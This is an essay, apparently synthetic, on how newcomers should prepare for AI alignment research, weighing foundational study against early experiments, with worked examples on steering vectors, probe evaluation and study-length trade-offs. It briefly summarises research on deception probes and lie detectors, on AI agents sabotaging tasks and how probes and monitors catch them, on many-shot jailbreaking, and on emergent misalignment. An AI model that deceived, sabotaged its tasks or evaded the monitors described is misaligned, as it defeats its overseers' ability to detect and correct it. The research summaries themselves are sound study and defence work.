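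The theory to look up here is the length, or norm, of a vector. Nanda tells learners to try many steering strengths because the model's behavior varies so much with them. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, every vector has length one, so $\alpha$ alone determines the strength. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* sets the strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream in each model.

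The programmer could finish this exercise without remembering the chain rule, because none of it involves a derivative. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steers the middle third of the layers in the same way, and notes that the method needs no access to gradients and doesn't change the model's parameters.

In the last step, the learner collects responses with and without the vector and asks a language model to rate how happy each one sounds. Adding the vector should raise the score. Single responses vary a lot, so the learner needs some statistics to compare averages over many of them. The learner also has to read the responses, because a broken model that just repeats "wonderful" might get a high score. As another control, they should try a random vector of the same length. Nanda mentions a published method for making models forget dangerous knowledge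 that supposedly relied on a meaningful steering vector. In follow-up work, a random vector did just as well, because any very long vector broke the model.

The exercise is good partly because learners know roughly what result to expect. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steering produced the intended emotion in 91% of tests on new examples, so someone whose scores don't change at any steering strength has good reason to look for a bug.

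It is also close to current research. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* then applied the method to open models, using only nine stories per emotion.

Justin Skycak worried that people who start from a goal cannot tell which topic they are missing. Here Nanda has mostly identified the missing topics for them. In his footnotes, he warns about the first token and advises trying many strengths. Without the advice about strengths, a learner might have tried one, seen no effect and concluded that steering doesn't work, with no sign in the output that they needed to read about vector norms. In their own projects, learners won't have this guidance unless a mentor supplies it.

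### Chan's reasons for early experiments

In December 2022, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan argued more generally for testing ideas early. He had been talking to newcomers, many of them in mentoring programmes such as MATS. A typical newcomer had read a few machine learning papers and somewhat more forum posts, and was trying to combine several recently learned ideas into an ambitious project.

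Chan advised them to "touch reality" as soon as possible, meaning to get an answer that could prove them wrong. This usually requires running an experiment, but theorists can do it by making an idea precise enough to prove new theorems about it. Writing code or inventing a formalism does not count until it produces such an answer.

Chan gave four reasons:

- Newcomers don't yet understand the field, so their ideas are probably bad, and a test shows them what they have misunderstood.
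- Other people's ideas may be bad too. Many machine learning papers have abstracts that go further than their results.
- Methods that work in a paper can fail elsewhere because they depend on details that nobody wrote down, and these failures add up when someone combines several unfamiliar methods.
- A concrete example makes an idea easier to explain. Without one, a newcomer and an adviser can each believe they have understood the other when they haven't, and the advice may then be worse than none.

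Chan had learned some of this from a project that failed after several months because published methods turned out to be unreliable.

The second and third reasons strengthen the case for starting early. If many published claims are wrong or fragile, someone who reads papers for a year without testing anything will pick up false beliefs along with true ones and be unable to tell them apart. This applies much less to linear algebra or probability, where textbooks are reliable. Chan's argument is therefore a reason to avoid long preparation from research papers, but it gives little reason to avoid taking a mathematics course first.

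Reviewing the post in December 2024, Chan still agreed with it and added motivation as a fifth reason. Chan now thought the vast majority of researchers need to produce concrete results, even small ones, to stay motivated. The original post missed this because Chan had focused on the projects and paid too little attention to the people doing them.

However, Chan no longer actively recommended the post, because the field had moved so far toward empirical work that fewer people needed the advice. When the post came out, ChatGPT was a month old and GPT-4 had not been released. People expected advanced AI to take longer and thought about safety in more conceptual terms. Two years later, researchers could test many of those conceptual questions on real models. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities became a major part of the field in 2023, and a first experiment in that area can be as simple as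 pasting a prompt into a chatbot. Anthropic had become the central employer of safety researchers, and newcomers knew it wanted junior staff who could produce machine learning results quickly. Several other researchers, including Nanda and Perez, had published similar advice.

The original post also described an opposite mistake, which Chan associated with academic and industry researchers. They run experiments but are reluctant to form detailed explanations of the results. If newcomers have become more like those researchers, this mistake is probably more common than it was in 2022, and urging people to experiment sooner will not correct it.

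### Teaching that starts from working code

Teachers of deep learning were having much the same argument before most alignment researchers were. In 2016 Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the online course provider fast.ai, complained that beginners had few resources, and that several of these opened with calculus theorems and never showed working code. She compared this to a world imagined by the mathematician Paul Lockhart, where children must study musical notation for over a decade before they are allowed to hear or play music.

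Students at fast.ai start with a complete network that solves a real problem, and have it working within 30 minutes. The course then teaches how the tools work. In a lesson on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, co-founder Jeremy Howard starts with three lines of code that call a library. He then rebuilds the network in a lower-level framework, and finally in plain Python.

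Thomas took this approach from the education professor David Perkins, who calls it teaching the whole game. Children have some idea of what baseball is before they start batting practice, so they know what the practice is for. Perkins uses the term "elementitis" for the habit of teaching every element before letting anyone do something complicated. Thomas argued that students who have seen the whole can see how the details fit into it, and will put up with the drier parts. She also drew on her own education. She had a doctorate in mathematics and had always done well in exams, but years of solving well-formulated problems had left her unprepared to find and define her own. When she began studying deep learning, she enjoyed the theorems and proofs, but they did not help her build models.

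Her statement promotes her own course and doesn't compare its students with those who learned in the usual order. But it answers part of Skycak's objection. A fast.ai student still learns the foundations, though later than usual, because a teacher has planned the steps from using the library to writing plain Python. Nanda's learners study the foundations only when a project requires it. They also start with a simplified version of research, since somebody else supplies the question, and finding a question was the skill Thomas had missed.

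### Advice from other mentors

Most of the recent advice for newcomers favors starting early, but it differs in what people should know first.

In *We do not live by course alone* (2026), Joe Rogero, who has helped teach several AI safety courses, describes often replying "None; go do stuff instead" when people on advising calls ask which course to take next. One example is a short memo, written in about a month of part-time work, on using publicly available information to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Rogero suggests choosing a topic that suits one's abilities and setting a deadline of weeks, not months.

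A commenter with 22 years in the technology industry objected that projects take time and sometimes money, which many people don't have, and that established organisations ignore outsiders anyway. Rogero disagreed about the organisations but conceded the point about time, and said the advice was for people with some slack in their lives. The objection about time also applies to courses, though a course may take only a small and predictable number of hours.

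BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* sets a clearer threshold, which is being able to read code, write basic functions and loops, and resolve errors. It advises people who can do this to do a project before they spend time on general study, and people who can't to learn to code first. BlueDot wrote this advice for people who had spent 30 hours on its introductory technical AI safety course. The programmer meets the threshold easily, and would find out with little effort whether they like the work. Similarly, many people who apply to work with Nanda at MATS are new to interpretability and spend a weekend on a small project. He expects them to learn more from this about whether the field suits them than they would from a lot of reading.

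*How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends learning somewhat more: Python, PyTorch, the version-control program Git, linear algebra, and some probability and calculus. It then advises newcomers to replicate an interesting paper and see what problems come up. Its author, who works in the field, suggests allowing about a year for learning and looking for a job.

A research lead at Timaeus, a small alignment research organisation, thinks people generally overestimate how much they should study. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024), they say that spending three to six months only studying is inefficient more often than not, and they suggest a series of increasingly difficult tasks instead. A newcomer who can code first implements any machine learning paper that comes with a walkthrough, then implements one from their own area without help, and then tries an open problem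 that looks like a weekend's work, though it will probably take longer. But the research lead had a doctorate in combinatorics and had spent a couple of years as a software engineer before entering the field, so they had already done much of the preparation they advise others to keep short.

Projects can also show people what they only think they know. In *Getting started independently in AI safety*, a fan of just-in-time learning recalls reading machine learning papers and believing they understood them, then needing the techniques for a project and finding they hadn't understood them at all. Alex Turner had instead forgotten what he learned, but neither of them noticed the problem through ordinary reading.

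*Advice for entering AI safety research* recommends that newcomers start by working on other people's ideas, and adds that a project can provide valuable experience even if it isn't about AI safety. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists some ready-made formats, including a three-day online hackathon run by the organisation Apart and a 30-hour project sprint from BlueDot. At ten hours a week, the programmer could finish the sprint in three weeks.

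### When experiments are slow or expensive

Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. In his earlier guide, he expected learners who knew the basics to run simple experiments on small models within minutes, often in a free online notebook. He tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power.

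Researchers who train models have to wait longer. If each run takes 16 hours, a five-day mini-project yields about five results, and if a run takes a week, it yields none. Perez works mostly on questions outside interpretability, some of which involve training, and his advice is largely about shortening the wait. He tries an idea in this order and skips a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to existing models in a chat window.
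2. Put examples of the desired behavior into the prompt, a few at first and then as many as possible.
3. Have the model produce many answers and let an automatic rating pick the best.
4. Fine-tune the model.
5. Use reinforcement learning, generally as a last resort.

Many ideas succeed or fail before the fourth step, so testing them never requires training a model. When Perez often needs long runs, he keeps them under about 16 hours so that he can start one in the evening and read the result in the morning. He does this by using smaller models or by testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset.

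The overnight limit suits people with day jobs even better. If they work two hours every weekday evening, a 16-hour run will finish before their next session. A five-day mini-project spread over about five weeks of evenings would leave room for roughly 25 overnight runs. However, they would have to pay for the computing and write code that can run unattended without crashing.

In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez divide research into two modes. In de-risk mode, a researcher tries to answer the most important question as fast as possible, with rough code in a notebook. Perez spends about 75% of his time this way. He used about 50 lines of code for his first test of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Extended project mode is for work with large amounts of computing or several collaborators,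 where a bug can force people to repeat an expensive run. It requires tests, code reviews and well-organised programs. Beginners can practise de-risking through mini-projects, but throwaway code teaches them little about extended projects.

Small experiments can also be misleading. Chan recommended toy examples and substitutes that take less work, such as prompting an existing model when the finished project would fine-tune one. Scott Emmons, another researcher, replied that improvements to deep learning methods often work on toy problems but fail on real ones, especially in reinforcement learning. He would keep experiments simple but use a capable model and varied tasks. Chan added a note agreeing that toy results are not enough. This matters a lot to someone testing whether an idea works, but less to someone who is only practising and will throw the result away.

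Starting early therefore prepares people well for questions that they can first explore by prompting or with short training runs, which include much of today's empirical alignment research. It prepares them less well for engineering large training runs. Nanda says that his curriculum prepares people for independent research and often for academic groups, but that most industry labs expect much stronger engineers, who can work in a large codebase with hundreds of other people. He writes that those skills take much longer to gain.

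## Errors that missing knowledge causes in early projects

Just-in-time learning works only if the learner can tell from a project that they lack some knowledge. Suppose the programmer tries to add a steering vector of 512 numbers to a residual stream of 768. PyTorch stops with an error that gives both sizes, so they know what to look up. If they instead build the vector from the wrong tokens, the program runs normally and produces a happiness score, so they have no reason to look anything up. This is a silent error, a mistake that leaves a plausible result, like the earlier gradient of 8 that should have been 24.

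Some of these errors are in measurement. A commenter on *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* ran into one in a small project that trained a model on mathematics problems. One script looked for the answer inside a particular tag and missed most answers that lacked it. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems both before and after training, but training raises its use of the tag from 30% of answers to 95%. Its measured accuracy would go from 18% to 57% with no improvement in mathematics. The commenter found the problem by comparing the scripts' results with those of a language model judge that people had checked.

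The next two examples are invented. Both use linear probes, which Neel Nanda expects learners to master in their first month.

### A deception probe with 91% accuracy

A learner trains a probe to detect deceptive statements and tests it on 1,000 new ones.

| | Flagged as deceptive | Passed as honest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive statements | 20 | 80 |
| 900 honest statements | 10 | 890 |

The probe is right 910 times, so its accuracy is 91%. But a program that calls every statement honest, without looking at the model at all, is right 900 times and scores 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

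$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{100} + \frac{890}{900}\right) \approx 0.59$$

The program that always answers "honest" gets 50% on this measure, and the probe gets 59%. Someone who has learned about unbalanced data in a machine learning course would probably check this at once, but without that knowledge they would accept the 91%.

The probe's usefulness also depends on how common deception is, which balanced accuracy doesn't take into account. The probe catches a fifth of the deceptive statements and flags only 1.1% of the honest ones, which might be useful if deception is common. But if only one statement in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 statements the probe catches 20 deceptive ones and wrongly flags about 1,100 honest ones.

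Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate and compare the probe with other methods at that rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a rate of 1% to compare ways of detecting when AI agents sabotage their tasks. For each agent, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent monitoring itself. On the largest Qwen model, the probe's lead over the separate monitor was 25 to 28 percentage points. A learner who reported only accuracy could not tell whether their own probe performed similarly.

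### A probe that fits random labels

Now suppose the learner has 500 statements and records 768 numbers of activity for each, as in GPT-2 Small. A linear probe has one weight for every number, plus a constant $b$. To fit the data perfectly, it is enough to solve

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 500,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity for a statement and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for true and −1 for false. That makes 500 equations in 769 unknowns. When there are more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any labels whatsoever, provided the equations are independent. They are independent if the points are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in some special way.

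The same thing happens on a sheet of paper. If three points aren't on one line, a straight line can separate the red ones from the blue ones in all eight ways of colouring them. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can do this for up to 769 points. Two identical statements can't be on opposite sides of the boundary, but if there are no duplicates, the learner could assign all 500 labels by tossing a coin and the probe would still score 100% on them. Even with 1,500 statements, a flat boundary could separate most random labellings.

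So a perfect score on the training data says nothing about whether the model represents truth. To find out, the learner can train on 400 statements and test on the other 100. If the labels are random, the probe will get about 50 right, give or take 10. (A score of 57 is therefore weak evidence.)

In a random-label control, researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe in exactly the same way. If the probe again reaches 100% accuracy on the training data, the original 100% was uninformative. On held-out data, accuracy should drop to chance, and if it doesn't, the evaluation code probably has a bug. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists missing checks of this kind among the common pitfalls of interpretability research.

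Linear algebra explains why the probe fits random labels, but a learner could know it well and never think to shuffle the labels as a check. That check comes from statistics and machine learning, so a foundations-first student who spent the first year on pure mathematics would be no less likely to make this mistake.

### Errors that held-out data misses

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their flaws. If every happy prompt in a dataset is about holidays, the held-out happy prompts are too.

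*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how much a lie detector's performance can depend on whether the model was told to lie. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, its detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating truthful responses from instructed lies, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived without any instruction. The difference appeared only when the researchers split the test set by whether the model had received an instruction.

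One possible reason is that such probes detect the instruction itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that stated no answer, so there was nothing to lie about. Its probes could still tell the instructions apart.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on text that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive. The text included sarcasm, statements by characters who couldn't know better, such as a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model only had to recite or translate. The probes often flagged these as deception.

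Learners have to think of the ways honest and deceptive text might differ by accident, because no textbook lists them. This depends more on knowing how models behave than on mathematics, and experiments are a good way to learn that.

### Chan's lost months

One of Lawrence Chan's first projects at CHAI, a research centre, was about an AI system that learns what people value by choosing which questions to ask them. To choose well, the system needs to estimate its own uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network can do this because it has a probability distribution over many settings of its parameters, rather than the single setting an ordinary network has. Computing this distribution exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers use algorithms that approximate it.

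Papers from 2015 to 2017, by professors Chan found impressive, reported good results with these algorithms. Chan's team tried to use one of the algorithms, but it was much harder to get working than they expected, and after several months the project had produced nothing. A few months later, an engineer at CHAI tested many such algorithms, including the one Chan's team had tried, and they often failed even on toy distributions with only four dimensions.

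Chan thinks working through a few toy problems at the start would have saved a lot of effort, and blames the team's excessive trust in authoritative papers. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* also warns that newcomers rarely challenge authority figures. More reading would not have helped Chan's team, because the papers misled them. The engineer's result couldn't have helped later newcomers much either, since Chan doesn't think anyone wrote it up.

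But the case also supports learning some foundations, because the team needed both an early toy test and someone who knew enough to design it. That person had to know that the algorithm only approximates a distribution, and what the correct distribution would look like in an example simple enough to work out. Someone who knew only how to call the library would have seen uncertainty estimates that looked normal.

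Toy tests are much better at ruling methods out than at confirming them. An algorithm that fails in four dimensions is unlikely to work for a network with thousands of parameters, but one that succeeds may still fail in the network. Scott Emmons, who warned Chan about this, believes many reinforcement learning papers describe methods that don't really work. Some researchers tried only toy examples, and others tried harder tasks but left out the failures.

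Interpretability now has a similar problem with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some hidden or unwanted behavior. One example is the model with a secret word from Nanda's suggested mini-projects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues found that the way researchers train in the behavior strongly affects how easily interpretability methods uncover it. A learner who finds the secret word has practised some useful techniques, but can't conclude that those techniques would uncover a secret that a model picked up in ordinary training.

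### Conviction before judgment

Chan also had some of the premature conviction that Nanda warns novices about, and once spent a month on networks with a tree-like structure because language seemed obviously tree-shaped. Chan spent most of that month fixing code, but had no other machine learning ideas at the time, so didn't take the difficulties as evidence against this one.

Nanda argues that an exciting result is more likely than usual to be wrong, because most true results are not exciting while a fair number of false ones are. In *My research process*, he adds that knowing this isn't enough and that researchers have to actively try to be skeptical. Novices also tend to overlook dull explanations, such as that one part of the network matters for every input, not specifically for their prompt.

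He also sees people strain to find a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing. They can easily find a false one by accident, because the usual significance test passes a useless method 5% of the time. Someone who tries 20 independent variants of such a method has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Learners who follow Nanda's advice to try many steering strengths should therefore confirm the best one on fresh prompts.

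*Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, by Paul Bogdan, a psychologist who worked with Nanda at MATS, reports that 26% of significant p-values (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) lie between 0.01 and 0.05 in studies with an adequate sample, compared with 80% when there is no effect. A researcher whose significant p-values are mostly around 0.03 therefore has reason to doubt the results.

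### Recent results that failed closer checks

Researchers with much more experience make elementary mistakes too. Several recent cases involve emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, by xplorer1, repeated the experiment on a small budget, and the model trained on insecure code got a higher misalignment score. But the model often answered ordinary questions with code, and the judge marked that code as misaligned because it was insecure. Without those answers, the difference from a model trained on secure code largely disappeared. This doesn't refute the original result, because xplorer1 used a cheaper training method, but it shows how a replication could have looked successful to someone who never read the outputs.

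Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judge settings and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual data, a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Without that control, a researcher could blame insecure code for an effect that many kinds of odd training data would produce. They also audited a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% agreement with human judges and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was true.

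In another case, described in *zroe1's Shortform*, zroe1 and colleagues were trying to replicate several well-received AI safety papers. According to zroe1, one of them was mostly false and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Readers can't check this because zroe1 declined to name the paper. Peer review doesn't reliably resolve such problems. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right.

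Most of these researchers were not beginners, which suggests that years of study offer limited protection against such mistakes. For the same reason, the cases can't show that people who start early make more of them than people who study first.

### What early-start mentors reply

Mentors who favor an early start accept that beginners will make mistakes, and try to limit the harm. A false conclusion does little harm if it comes from a three-day project that nobody will build on. Nanda even considers it good experience to pursue a seemingly brilliant idea once or twice and discover that it was wrong. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) describes a sabbatical spent learning AI safety partly in this way. Some of the projects produced useful results, and the others failed fast.

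This reply holds only if learners discover their mistakes. Someone who finishes a mini-project still trusting the 91% probe will take a false belief into the next project. Mentors therefore recommend several checks.

Comparison with a simple baseline would immediately reveal the problem with the 91% probe. Nanda tells researchers to compare a new method with whatever people would otherwise use, such as a changed prompt instead of a steering vector, and to tune that alternative with equal effort. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends choosing an objective task at the start, so that results on the task show whether the research achieved anything. This restores some of the signal that just-in-time learning needs, although a badly chosen score would mislead the learner here too.

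A learner who replicates a paper can compare their results with the published ones. If the two disagree, a beginner may not know whether they made a mistake, the method depends on details nobody wrote down, or the paper is wrong. One reply to zroe1 worried about people confusing the last two. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* reports that participants in a 2026 replication fellowship found incomplete code, and settings that differed from those in the papers. Matching results can mislead too, because a learner who reuses the original data and scoring also reproduces any flaws in them. Chan worries that many people doing replications are too trusting to catch errors, since they are usually very junior and hesitate to criticise established work.

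A mentor can point out standard baselines and challenge the learner's conclusions, and a weekly meeting made more difference than Nanda expected. But a mentor who sees mostly graphs could easily miss a script that skips every answer without a tag.

The programmer could learn about held-out data, unbalanced classes and shuffled labels in a few evenings, and would use them in nearly every project. Waiting to learn them until they are needed works poorly, because the programmer would start only after making the errors. *7 traps* advises newcomers to learn most things as they need them, but makes an exception for basic machine learning, linear algebra, calculus and probability, which it says to learn very well.

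Choosing the right control for a new question is much harder. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice when researchers inject a concept into their internal activity. The injection might make a model say yes to everything, so the researchers also asked 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used the same kind of control and found little general bias toward yes. But in 16.3% of coherent trials with the injection, one model also said yes to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting a cow. At some layers, the apparent introspection seemed to be a bias toward yes on that kind of prompt.

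*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injection barely changed the answers to easy factual questions, but raised the probability of a "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that confused the model. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the one on questions about introspection. A learner who had run only the control with easy questions could reasonably have concluded that no more controls were needed.

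## How long to prepare, and why preparation often does not end

Fear of making such mistakes is a good reason to spend a few more evenings studying, but that reason will always apply, because no course covers every control a researcher will need. People who prepare for alignment research alone also have no exam date to end their studying, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop.

### Why study has no natural end

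Preparation often does not end, partly because most texts refer the reader to other texts. The programmer reading about sparse autoencoders will find references to dictionary learning, an older family of methods for describing data as combinations of a few reusable parts. These may lead to compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from very few measurements, and then to convex optimisation and random matrices. Each step looks reasonable. A person can use a sparse autoencoder without knowing any of this, but the programmer may not realise that until they try.

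Justin Skycak could write a finite list of mathematics for machine learning because he started from a fixed goal. Newcomers who haven't chosen a research topic can't tell which references to ignore. According to *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, working through everything on MIRI's list or in John Wentworth's guide normally takes several years, while a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. The estimate for getting near the frontier is a guess from 2022, and there is more to read now. But even if that time has doubled, a newcomer could get there without finishing either list.

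Courses are also more steadily rewarding than experiments. An evening of exercises usually ends with some right answers, while an evening of research may be spent entirely on installing software. Jay Bailey, a software engineer who moved into AI safety, describes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* having many such problems on an interpretability project and struggling to put in the hours. Bailey blamed a general lack of productivity at the time, and only later realised that the problem was not knowing how to start the task. Bailey also put off asking a collaborator for information, thinking a smarter person wouldn't need it. Someone in that position could easily go back to a textbook when they only need a short explanation from a colleague.

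Research isn't always this discouraging. Earlier the same year, Bailey and another MATS participant wondered whether GPT-3 would get better at deception if it wrote out its reasoning first. They tested the idea, found that it did, and wrote up the result within a day or two, a speed Bailey found extremely exciting. A newcomer who has only tried large projects may therefore think research is more discouraging than it is.

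People can also spend their time searching for the best way to prepare instead of preparing. In a comment on Neel Nanda's guide, a recent graduate asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. The worry was sensible, since each area needs different preparation and a wrong choice wastes time. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. He thought it was valuable to know the key recent papers in each area, and admitted that trying things helps less with deciding which research matters most. But he often sees people obsess over finding the optimal thing to do and forget that at some point they have to do something.

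The person who answered would follow links until an article recommended a different path, consider switching, and then keep reading until the next article recommended another. They thought they would have done and learned much more by simply trying something. Reading advice about how to begin can go on indefinitely, and the large number of study guides makes this worse.

Some people also keep preparing because they overestimate the standard. Bailey points out that people mostly see the field's more impressive results, because those are the ones others share, and mistake them for average work. Newcomers who compare themselves with such papers will feel unready for a long time. Bailey suggests aiming for median work first, then good work, and only then top work.

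Bailey had made a related mistake at MATS. Surrounded by people who wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, Bailey spent a lot of time studying mathematics, with little prospect of catching up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads. Working through a rigorous linear algebra textbook took longer than Bailey thinks was necessary, but it taught very well what a basis is, which later helped with interpretability. Bailey eventually found work in the British government's AI safety task force, which was hiring people to evaluate models. Experience with language models and software engineering was more useful preparation for that work than mathematics.

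*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a more typical case of over-preparation. A senior software developer set aside about six months of 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI lab, but did not manage it that year. The developer completed a machine learning safety bootcamp but spent too long reading and taking notes on an AI safety course, despite being clearly better suited to experiments. Too much theory was only one cause. The developer also emigrated that summer after the war in Ukraine began, and read English too slowly to get through the literature.

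### A simple model of when to stop

A formula can make the cost of studying too long or too little more concrete. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a person has $H$ months of full-time work before their research stops mattering. They study for the first $T$ months and do research for the rest. The quality of their research runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how long they studied:

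$$\text{quality} = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ (tau) sets how slowly they learn. With $\tau = 3$, quality is 63% after three months of study, 86% after six and 98% after twelve. Total output, measured in months of work at full quality, is the time left multiplied by the quality:

$$\text{output} = (H - T)\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

Another month of study improves all the remaining months of research but also removes one of them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the gain and the loss are equal. If $x = T/\tau$, the condition is

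$$e^x + x = 1 + \frac{H}{\tau}.$$

For $\tau = 3$, the best $T$ is about 7.1 months when $H$ is 36 and 3.9 months when $H$ is 12. The exact length doesn't matter much. With 36 months available, studying for five to ten months produces at least 95% as much as the best plan, though studying for 18 months produces only 69% as much.

So far the formula favours study, because it assumes that people learn nothing from doing research. Now suppose research teaches at a fraction $r$ of the speed of study. After $s$ months of research, quality has risen to

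$$1 - e^{-(T + rs)/\tau}.$$

Adding this up over the $H - T$ months of research gives a new total, and the best length of study becomes much shorter:

| Speed of learning from research, $r$ | Best $T$ when $H = 12$ | Best $T$ when $H = 36$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 0.25 | 2.9 months | 4.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $r = 1$ there is no reason to study first, since a person learns just as fast by doing research and also produces something. At $r = 0.5$, a person with a long horizon should start research when their work is only about half as good as it could be, which may feel much too early to them.

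Advocates of learning foundations first would correctly object that $r$ isn't constant. For someone who can't yet load a model or interpret an error message, $r$ is close to zero, so they have to study until it rises, whatever value it later reaches. In these terms, Nanda thinks $r$ rises within about a month of full-time study, while Skycak thinks it stays low until a student has learned the underlying mathematics properly.

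The programmer's part-time schedule also changes the answer. Three months of full-time study is about 600 hours, which would take them about 14 months, so their $\tau$ is 14. With three years ahead of them and $r = 0.5$, their best $T$ is about seven months. This is longer than the full-time learner's two months, but it is fewer hours, about 290 compared with 415. The number of hours is lower because they will do less research afterwards for the extra study to improve.

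The formula leaves out a lot:

- People forget what they don't use, as Alex Turner did, which makes early study worth less.
- People can return to a textbook in the middle of a project, so they don't have to get the length of study right in one attempt.
- Research taste comes mostly from doing research, so for that skill $r$ could be above 1.
- A convincing but false result can do harm, and the formula counts it as a small positive contribution. This is a reason to study longer, or at least not to publish early attempts.
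- Some months matter more than others, and a single lucky project may be worth more than years of competent ones.

It also ignores money and motivation, which in practice often decide when someone stops.

### The argument from short timelines

The length of $H$ depends partly on how soon AI systems can do the research themselves. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their estimates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

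Their main evidence came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple extrapolations of several trends then gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

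Advisers who expect something like this argue that newcomers should start research immediately. A doctorate begun now would end years after the forecast date. Even six months with textbooks would take about half of the remaining time. That would be the more valuable half if early safety results influence how companies build the later systems. The formula also recommends less study when the horizon is shorter.

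One reply is that nobody knows the date, and the same group's forecasts moved a long way within 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. They made the large revision less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believe had already happened.

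Someone who redesigned their education after each of these updates would have had several plans in one year. But all three updates moved the forecast earlier, so the instability gives no particular reason to expect a later date. The forecast also depends on there being no slowdown, even though the forecasters are calling for one.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks there could be much more time. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. This is a later milestone than the superhuman researcher, and Ord spoke before METR's estimate came out. He said that transformative AI within nine months was unlikely but couldn't be ruled out.

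Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines has advantages, since it is more concrete and more neglected, and society is least prepared for that case. But he rejects blanket advice to work only on things that pay off within a year or two. He wants different people to specialise in different timelines, so that the field as a whole is ready for several. On this view, some newcomers should study for longer than the November forecast would justify, and others should start at once. Ord also warns people not to treat uncertainty as permission to pick the timeline they find most convenient. Newcomers should be a little suspicious of their timelines if these happen to justify studying as much or as little as they would like.

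In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd suggests that people consider when their own impact will peak under various assumptions about AI. An experienced engineer might be able to contribute within months, while a first-year student's best years are probably further off. Todd argues that there is still time to invest in oneself under all but the most extreme short timelines. The November forecast is close to that extreme.

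The other reply is that lasting knowledge is useful if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. The formula partly supports this. Suppose a full-time learner thinks horizons of 12 and 36 months are equally likely, and $r = 0$. If they plan for 12 months and get 36, they lose the equivalent of 2.8 months of full-quality research compared with the best plan. If they plan for 36 and get 12, they lose only 1.4 months, because the shorter horizon leaves less research to lose. The best compromise is to study for about 5.9 months, which is closer to the plan for the longer horizon.

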